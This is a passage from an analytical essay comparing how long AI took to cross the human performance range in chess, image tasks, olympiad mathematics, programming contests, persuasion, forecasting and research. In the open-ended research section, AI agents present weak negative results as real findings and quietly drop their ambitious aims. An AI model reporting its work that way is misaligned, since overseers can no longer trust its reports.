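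Practitioners can perform about equally well even when much better performance is possible. Before antibiotics, the best doctor could do little more for a patient with a severe bacterial infection than an ordinary one. Penicillin then saved many of these patients, whichever doctor prescribed it. Therapists may likewise get similar results because they use similar methods, and an AI system that found a better method could do far better than any of them.

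People might also take a while to notice that AI had passed the best people in such a field. The therapists at the counselling centre had treated an average of 39 patients each, but outcomes varied so much that it would take about 800 patients per therapist to distinguish an average therapist from one who is a standard deviation better.

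## How long AI took to cross the human range in games

An equation on paper matched the average clinician in the 1940s, while chess programs took about half a century to get from a beginner's level to the world champion's. It is tempting to conclude that a wide human range takes long to cross and a narrow one doesn't. But the crossing time depends on two quantities:

crossing time = width of the human range / rate of progress on the same scale

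The width of the human range can change a lot without affecting how long AI takes to cross it. If chess games had always ended after ten moves, the range would be only about a third as wide, according to the simple model of how small advantages add up. But programs would have overtaken the same people on roughly the same dates, gaining about a third as many points per year.

Inferring a slow crossing from a wide human range therefore requires assuming how fast AI will improve within that range. Before AI reaches the level of a weak human performer, a forecaster can only measure how fast it is improving below that level. That rate helps predict the crossing time only if it stays the same once AI enters the human range, which can be checked for chess.

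### Forty-nine years of computer chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 1957 as the latest date by which a program played at a beginner's level, a rating of about 800. The evidence is thin. It comes from a graph in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which doesn't seem to give a source. The machine was probably Alex Bernstein's program, which the Chess Programming Wiki calls the first complete chess program. A 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles gives a machine a rating above 1,000 in about 1950, also without a source. AI Impacts chose Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and the later date makes the crossing shorter.

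The top of the range has better records. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2,851, and Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882, from 2014, is also lower than Rybka's rating. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall.

Using Deep Blue's win as the end would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40, and using Coles's date as the start would lengthen it to 56. A stricter start could be the first time a program beat a person under tournament conditions, which Mac Hack VI did in 1967, according to El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026). Deep Blue's win still came 30 years after that. In between, the chess master David Levy won a match against the program Chess 4.7 in 1978,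 and Kasparov beat Deep Thought in 1989 and Deep Blue in 1996.

Going from 800 to Kasparov's 2,851 is a gain of 2,051 points in 49 years, or about 42 points a year. The table compares this rate with those for the ranges below and above. Its lowest level is a player that picks moves at random, which Kolasani and colleagues rated at −122 on Chess.com's scale after it played thousands of games against a weak engine.

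| Stretch | Rating points | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves to human beginner | about 900 | about 0 | too fast to measure |
| Human beginner to best human, 1957 to 2006 | 2,051 | 49 | 42 |
| Beyond the best human, 2006 to 2020 | 656 | 14 | 47 |

Programs improved at about the same pace within the human range as above it, which supports the narrow view's premise that AI doesn't slow down at the human level. But the conclusion that AI crosses the human range quickly fails for chess, because at that pace programs took half a century to go from beginner to champion level.

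The pace of progress below the human range would have been a poor guide to how long AI would take to cross it. The first complete program apparently played like a beginner from the start. Even if we count from the first electronic computers in the mid-1940s, it took only about 12 years to cover those 900 points. A forecaster in 1957 who expected that pace to continue would have predicted that crossing the human range would take about 27 years, but it took 49.

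These rates are rough. The figure of 42 points a year is an average between two dates, one of which is doubtful, and it doesn't show whether programs improved smoothly. The later ratings also come largely from games between engines.

### Go, draughts and StarCraft

The crossing also took decades in games other than chess. AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in both Go and draughts. In StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level.

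The StarCraft figure isn't a full crossing time, because it ends in 2019, when the program AlphaStar reached a level still short of the best human. StarCraft came out in 1998, so AI was somewhere in the human range for nearly all of the game's history up to then.

These cases can't show whether AI takes longer to cross wider human ranges, because that would require measuring the range in each game on a common scale. Rating points don't provide such a scale, because they also depend on how long a game lasts and how much luck it involves.

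### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, crossed the human range in chess in a few hours. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games, so it learned by playing against itself, at first almost at random. In each position, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used these suggestions to choose a move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search had chosen. The improved network played better games, which gave it better examples to learn from.

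After four hours of this, AlphaZero had a higher rating than Stockfish 8, according to Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy*, which takes the figure from Wikipedia. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's eventual rating just below 3,500, based on a small graph by AlphaZero's developers. AlphaZero therefore passed both the beginner and the champion within four hours. Forty-nine years is more than 100,000 times as long, although the human range was equally wide.

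The two times differ so much because the 49 years include inventing the methods, building faster computers and finding funding, while the four hours cover only the training of one system. That training followed decades of research on search and neural networks, including DeepMind's own work on the Go program AlphaGo. It also depended on running thousands of chips at once. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, which would take a single chip more than two years.

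Sereda adds that MuZero, a 2019 successor, matched AlphaZero's performance without being given the rules. It needed less human knowledge of chess, but it still built on the earlier research.

The same distinction applies to people. Carlsen was 23 when he set his rating record, so he went from beginner to the top of the human range in well under 23 years. But he could study what generations of players had worked out before him, so people as a whole needed more than 23 years to learn to play chess that well.

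Someone who wants to know how long people will have between a weak AI system and one that outperforms everybody should count from the appearance of the first weak system. For chess, that gives 49 years. Training time matters more in a field that AI hasn't yet entered. If nobody had written a chess program before AlphaZero, it might already have been superhuman when the public first saw it, and crossing the human range would have taken four hours by either measure.

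### Are games a fair test?

One of Scott Alexander's readers suggested that people may have studied these games because humans and machines both had a chance of winning. A competent programmer can write a perfect noughts-and-crosses program in an afternoon, and nobody tracks its progress from beginner to champion. A list of games that are famous in AI research will therefore include too many in which AI crossed the human range slowly.

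This objection is less convincing for chess, because researchers chose it before they knew how well machines would play. Kolasani and colleagues cite early work on chess by Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Shannon's paper appeared in 1950, seven years before Bernstein's program. Even if the sample is biased, the crossings in it were slow, so AI doesn't cross every human range almost at once. But the sample doesn't show how common slow crossings are.

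Another objection is that early programs played by brute force, searching through huge numbers of positions, so their progress may have come mostly from faster computers. If doubling a computer's speed adds 60 rating points and speed doubles every 18 months, a chess program will gain 40 points a year from faster hardware alone.

The crossing time in chess depends only on when programs passed a beginner and a champion, not on the method they used. But the method matters for predictions about other skills. If programs improved mainly because they could search more positions, we can learn little from their rate of progress about tasks where search is less useful, such as writing a novel.

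Funding and hardware have also changed since 1957, so a modern effort might be much faster. Some evidence supports this. The crossing that started in 1957 took 49 years, the one that started in 1998 took about 20 years to get close to the top, and image classification took three. But draughts took less time than chess even though work on both began in the 1950s, so the starting date isn't the only factor. The sample is also very small.

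If each doubling of computer speed adds a fixed number of rating points, steady growth in computing power produces a steady gain in rating, so faster computers alone don't imply that progress in chess should have sped up. The gain of 42 points a year already includes the effect of that growth. A sudden rise in spending or a new method could still make progress much faster.

### A second crossing by language models

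General-purpose language models are now crossing the same range without a chess engine's search. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions a second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", an approach Kelly says mirrors human play. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes some of the strongest of these models, and the resemblance to human thinking is loose. Still, the models' progress can show whether every method takes decades to cross the human range.

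Language models played chess very badly at first. In an early version of the LLM CHESS benchmark, Saplin found that no model won a game against a program that chose its moves at random. For the later version, Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against the same kind of opponent. Models designed to reason at length before answering won 45 percent of their games on average, while the others won 0.7 percent. Most of the games played by this second group ended because the models failed to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing illegal moves.

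The researchers then tested several of the better models against an engine with adjustable strength. The best was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which had a rating of 758 at its low reasoning setting, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player. *ChessArena* (2026) reports a similar result. It covers more than 800 games by 13 models, none of which beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays at the level of a human amateur.

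Newer models are far better. The table gives selected November 2026 ratings from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. "High" and "medium" are settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Model | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 299 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 118 |
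| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 83 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1,334 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1,963 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2,178 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1,996 | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2,243 | 13 |

Chessbenchllm ties its scale to Lichess ratings by having the models play engines that already have them. It assigns 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows, to a player that picks moves at random. GPT-4 and o1 rated below that, partly because a model loses the game if it makes an illegal move and fails to correct it.

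It is unclear when this crossing began. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older type of model that just continues a text, was well above beginner level in 2023, and no other model on the list beat it until Gemini 3 Pro more than two years later. By November 2026, the crossing had lasted 38 months if it began with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, or 19 months if it began with o3. Either way, language models have come most of the way from beginner to champion in a few years, though they had an enormous amount of human writing about chess to learn from.

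One model can also cover much of the human range by reasoning for longer. Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 1,963 at its high reasoning setting and 623 at medium. The high setting costs about eight times as much per game ($2.19 compared with $0.26).

Ratings of the same model also differ widely between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2,178 on chessbenchllm and 1,869 on a leaderboard quoted by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. It is rated only 1,149 on another test, ChessBench, according to jonathan (2026) in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post with an AI-written summary.

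The scales differ, and so do the instructions given to the models. Kolasani and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73 percent against a random mover when it had to ask for the board and the list of legal moves, and 97 percent when the prompt included them. The difference is about 410 points by the Elo formula.

Language models also have weaknesses that a rating doesn't show. Carlsen played ChatGPT in July 2025 and won without losing a piece, El Periódico reports. He said it had played the opening very well but hadn't known how to follow it up. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Stockfish to track games between leading models and found the same pattern. The models were roughly level in the opening, but the weaker ones fell behind and made more illegal moves as the game went on. Chessbenchllm predicts that models would do worse against people than their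 ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses.

Being good at chess doesn't make a model good at other games. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2, rated almost 400 points lower at chess, won the most at poker.

Developers can get a much higher rating by building part of a chess engine into a language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a small model rated 2,697. Queen contains a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which is rated 2,987 by itself. Without that network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen's grandmaster-level rating comes from the engine, so it doesn't count as a second crossing.

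How long language models will take to cross the rest of the human range in chess depends on which recent rate continues. Chessbenchllm roughly estimates the best model's rating on FIDE's scale at 1,735 in November 2025, 2,040 in February 2026 and 2,132 in November 2026. Carlsen's record is 750 points above the November 2026 estimate. At the average rate for the whole year, language models would close that gap in just under two years, but at the rate since February they would take about six. The latest rating rests on 13 games and could easily be wrong by 200 points, so we can't tell whether progress has slowed. At the early chess programs' rate of 42 points a year, closing the gap would take 18 years.

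## How long AI took to cross the human range in mathematics, programming and professional work

AI took decades to get from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, but games may be unusual. Most professional work lacks the scores and dates needed to measure how long AI takes to cross the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a forum post comparing people with programs, points out that developers test some systems only against experts, so there is no record of when those systems passed a beginner or an average person.

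### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. In the usual test, a person or program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people without training, who got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. The better of two annotators who had studied the categories got 94.9 percent.

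The best program in the 2010 ImageNet contest scored 71.8 percent. The neural network AlexNet reached 84.7 percent in 2012, and another network reached 95.5 percent in 2015, so AI crossed the human range in three years. It had taken at least 14 years to reach the untrained human level, counting from an early neural network of 1998. AI therefore crossed the human range in less than a quarter of the time it took to reach it, which fits the narrow view.

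Both endpoints are fairly uncertain. Nobody competes seriously at ImageNet, so a talented person with enough practice might beat 94.9 percent. If the weak endpoint were the best of the five untrained people instead of the median, AlexNet would not have reached it, and the crossing would have taken less than three years. The result also may not apply to other pictures. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed the models in real-world applications.

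Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that 14 ophthalmologists, judged against the pooled opinion of several experts, caught an average of 82 percent of cases (sensitivity) and correctly cleared an average of 95 percent of people without the disease (specificity). The first automated system, in 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4 percent and a specificity of 83.5 percent. In late 2016, a Google system reached 97.5 and 93.4 percent, about level with the eight ophthalmologists in the same study.

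The two dates are twenty years apart, although Johnson calls this a passage of about ten years. The first system already performed just below the specialists, and nobody tested untrained people, so this doesn't show AI crossing the full human range.

AI didn't improve steadily over those twenty years. Adding the two percentages gives a crude total of 177 for the ophthalmologists and 172 for the 1996 system, but only 163 for a system from 2007 and 156 for one from 2013. Researchers tested these systems on different sets of images, which may explain the apparent decline. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a fairer comparison of seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images from American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. Whether AI has passed the specialists therefore depends on the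 system and the patients.

### Olympiad mathematics

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), who must be under 20, get six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Ranks in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* imply that the median contestant in 2026 scored 16 out of 42, and that a score of 26 was higher than those of 87 percent of contestants. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. These scores are an extreme case of range restriction, since countries send their best students and most adults would probably score close to zero.

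AI first did well at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. The IMO's *Results* lists 58 gold medals among 609 contestants that year, so the systems outscored about 90 percent of them. But the systems took up to three days on some problems, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. The IMO didn't officially grade AI systems until 2025.

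In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Google DeepMind (2025) says IMO coordinators graded it by the same criteria they used for the students. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, but former medallists marked its proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The Independent reports that the organisers recognised only DeepMind's result, because OpenAI hadn't officially entered.

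AI's rank among the contestants hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The students found the 2025 problems easier, averaging 44 percent compared with 38 percent in 2024, and AI's 35 points exactly met the gold cut-off, which 72 of the 630 contestants reached. AI improved mainly in speed and in no longer needing the problems translated into formal language. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the problems Deep Think solved were no harder than ones it was already known to be able to solve.

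*MathArena* (2025) tested models on newly released competitions. The top models beat the top 1 percent of human participants in the competitions it covered. But on the 2025 IMO, which requires full proofs, models scored below 40 percent, or less than 17 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

Several systems got perfect scores in 2026, but with different kinds of marking:

- Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 each scored 42. Xiaohongshu says the solutions went to the organisers for marking, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) describes both results as officially graded.
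- An investor reported 42 points for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul says AI agents marked these.
- An NVIDIA system scored 30 under official grading, as Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, report. The gold cut-off was 29, according to British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

Scores from AI graders deserve some caution. NVIDIA's own AI graders gave its system about 32 points, which was higher than its official score. The entire difference came from two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

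A model's score also depends on the software that organises its work. In unofficial runs for the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points with its developer's own software and 32.0 with AutoFyn, which would earn bronze and gold respectively by the official boundaries.

If the official marks are as reported, AI took two years to go from beating nine-tenths of the contestants to equalling the best of them. It can't outscore the best contestants, because they reach the exam's maximum of 42 points. The date when AI passed the median contestant is unknown, because its first recorded result was already far above the median.

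The human range in mathematics extends well beyond contests for teenagers. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy, and that one had already appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

### Programming contests

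Codeforces is a website where programmers compete to solve problems against the clock, and its ratings use the Elo formula. The median rating among about 89,000 active users was 1,143. A rating of 2,400 is in the top 1 percent, and 2,700 is above about 99.9 percent of competitors, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026). The highest rating in *Codeforces rating distribution* is 3,792, which is 2,649 points above the median. The gap between a chess beginner and Garry Kasparov is smaller, at 2,051 points.

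Researchers usually have to infer a language model's rating. *When Elo Lies* (2026) describes one method, which estimates where the model would have finished in a past contest and finds the rating that predicts that rank. Another method uses each problem's difficulty rating. A contestant has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating, so a contestant rated 3,100 should solve half the problems rated 3,100 and 91 percent of those rated 2,700. *When Elo Lies* warns that language models' Codeforces-based ratings contain hidden biases.

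DeepMind reported in 2022 that its program AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median competitor in programming contests. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) loosely approximates the published rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, as 3,100. If that is about right, AI took four years to cover nearly three-quarters of the distance from the median competitor to the best.

A model rated 3,100 is better than more than 99.9 percent of users, but the best person would still be expected to beat it about 98 times out of 100. The top quarter of the range contains fewer than one user in a thousand.

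### Why a test percentage is not a human scale

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Human test-takers averaged 60 percent. The best AI system scored 3.0 percent in May 2025 and 92.5 percent in July 2026, so AI passed the average test-taker within those 14 months.

An average alone doesn't show how long AI took to cross the human range. If half the test-takers scored 20 percent and the other half 100, the average would be 60, and an AI system scoring 92.5 would be behind half of them. If everyone scored between 55 and 65, the average could also be 60, but the same system would be far ahead of everyone.

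The percentage also depends on how hard the puzzles are. If every puzzle were equally difficult and the chance of solving it followed the Codeforces formula, going from 3.0 to 92.5 percent would be a gain of 1,040 rating points. On puzzles 1,000 points harder, the same gain would take a system from 0.01 percent to less than 4 percent, and progress would seem to have barely started. On puzzles 1,000 points easier, the system would go from 91 percent to almost 100, and most of the progress would seem to have happened earlier.

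A percentage score is more useful when many people take the same test and the researchers publish the full distribution of scores. Even then, it can't distinguish between people or AI systems that answer every question correctly.

### Persuasion and forecasting

In the main experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a neutral chat about something else:

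| Persuader | Average shift in attitude, points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The highest individual estimate was 9.9, for a coached debater, which is only about twice the average for members of the public. These conversations took place between about November 2025 and April 2026, so AI had passed the top of the range from the average person to the best by then. It is unclear when AI entered this range, because earlier studies used different tasks and less skilled people.

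AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to a similar length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This tie suggests that AI was no better than the best debaters at choosing what to say in 50 words. The unrestricted result matters more for AI's effects on the world, because a political campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

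AI was also better at persuading people to give money to charity. When they could donate part of a £1 bonus, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But the effects on attitudes mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study didn't include experienced politicians or salespeople, or persuasion between people who know each other.

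Forecasting has fairly clear human levels, from ordinary members of the public to superforecasters. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model had overtaken the public's median forecast by October 2025 but still trailed the superforecasters. Its average squared error was 0.101, and theirs was 0.081. Answering 50 percent to every question would give 0.25.

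### Open-ended research

AI has done much worse at research in which nobody specifies the steps or the measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers about AI to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more for running experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

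The agents completed all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model credit. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one project with a different model and different software had nearly all the same problems.

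Shockley's hurdles help to explain why the agents produced such poor papers despite their strong engineering. They cleared the hurdle of doing the work but failed at recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave human researchers the same questions and six days to work on them, so we don't know how a weak researcher would have scored or whether the agents were within the human range.

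Some AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one at a 2025 workshop, but that is weak evidence of ability. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

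### Does a wider range take longer to cross?

The table gives the dates for each domain. A blank means that the human endpoint or the date is missing.

| Domain | Human endpoints | AI entered | AI left | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Median untrained person (81%) to trained annotator (94.9%) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Average specialist only | | 2016, on one study's images | |
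| Olympiad mathematics | Median contestant (16 points in 2026) to full marks (42) | By July 2024 | July 2026, a tie | At least 2 years |
| Codeforces | Median user (1,143) to best (3,792) | 2022 | | Unfinished after 4 years, going by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average test-taker only (60%) | | | |
| Persuasion by text | Average member of the public (4.7) to best individual (9.9) | | By April 2026 | |
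| Forecasting | Public median to superforecasters | By October 2025 | | |
| Open-ended AI research | | | | |

These domains don't show that AI takes longer to cross a wider human range. Most of the scales can't be compared, but chess and Codeforces use the same rating formula. Chess programs gained 42 points a year within the human range. On Codeforces, AI gained about 490 points a year, more than ten times as many, over a wider range. A rating point doesn't represent the same amount of skill in both, but the difference would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

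The two image tasks also go against the idea. The first retinopathy system was only 5 points behind the specialists on the crude total, but AI took another twenty years to match them. On ImageNet, the median untrained person made nearly four times as many errors as the trained annotator, and AI went from the first level to the second in three years. In both tasks, AI matched the experts by using neural networks trained on large collections of images. The time each crossing took depended partly on how long AI had already been in the human range when that method arrived.

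The date AI entered the human range seems to predict how long it took to cross that range better than the range's width does, since later crossings have mostly been shorter. But many recent crossings were made by the same few language models, so they are not independent evidence of faster progress.

The dates also make recent crossings look faster than they are, because they cover only completed crossings. If AI entered the human range at a task in 2022 and needs 30 years to cross it, that crossing can't be listed until 2052. Of the tasks where AI entered the range in 2022, a list made in 2026 can include only those it crossed within four years. Open-ended research could turn out to be one of the slow tasks, and AI may not have entered the human range there yet.
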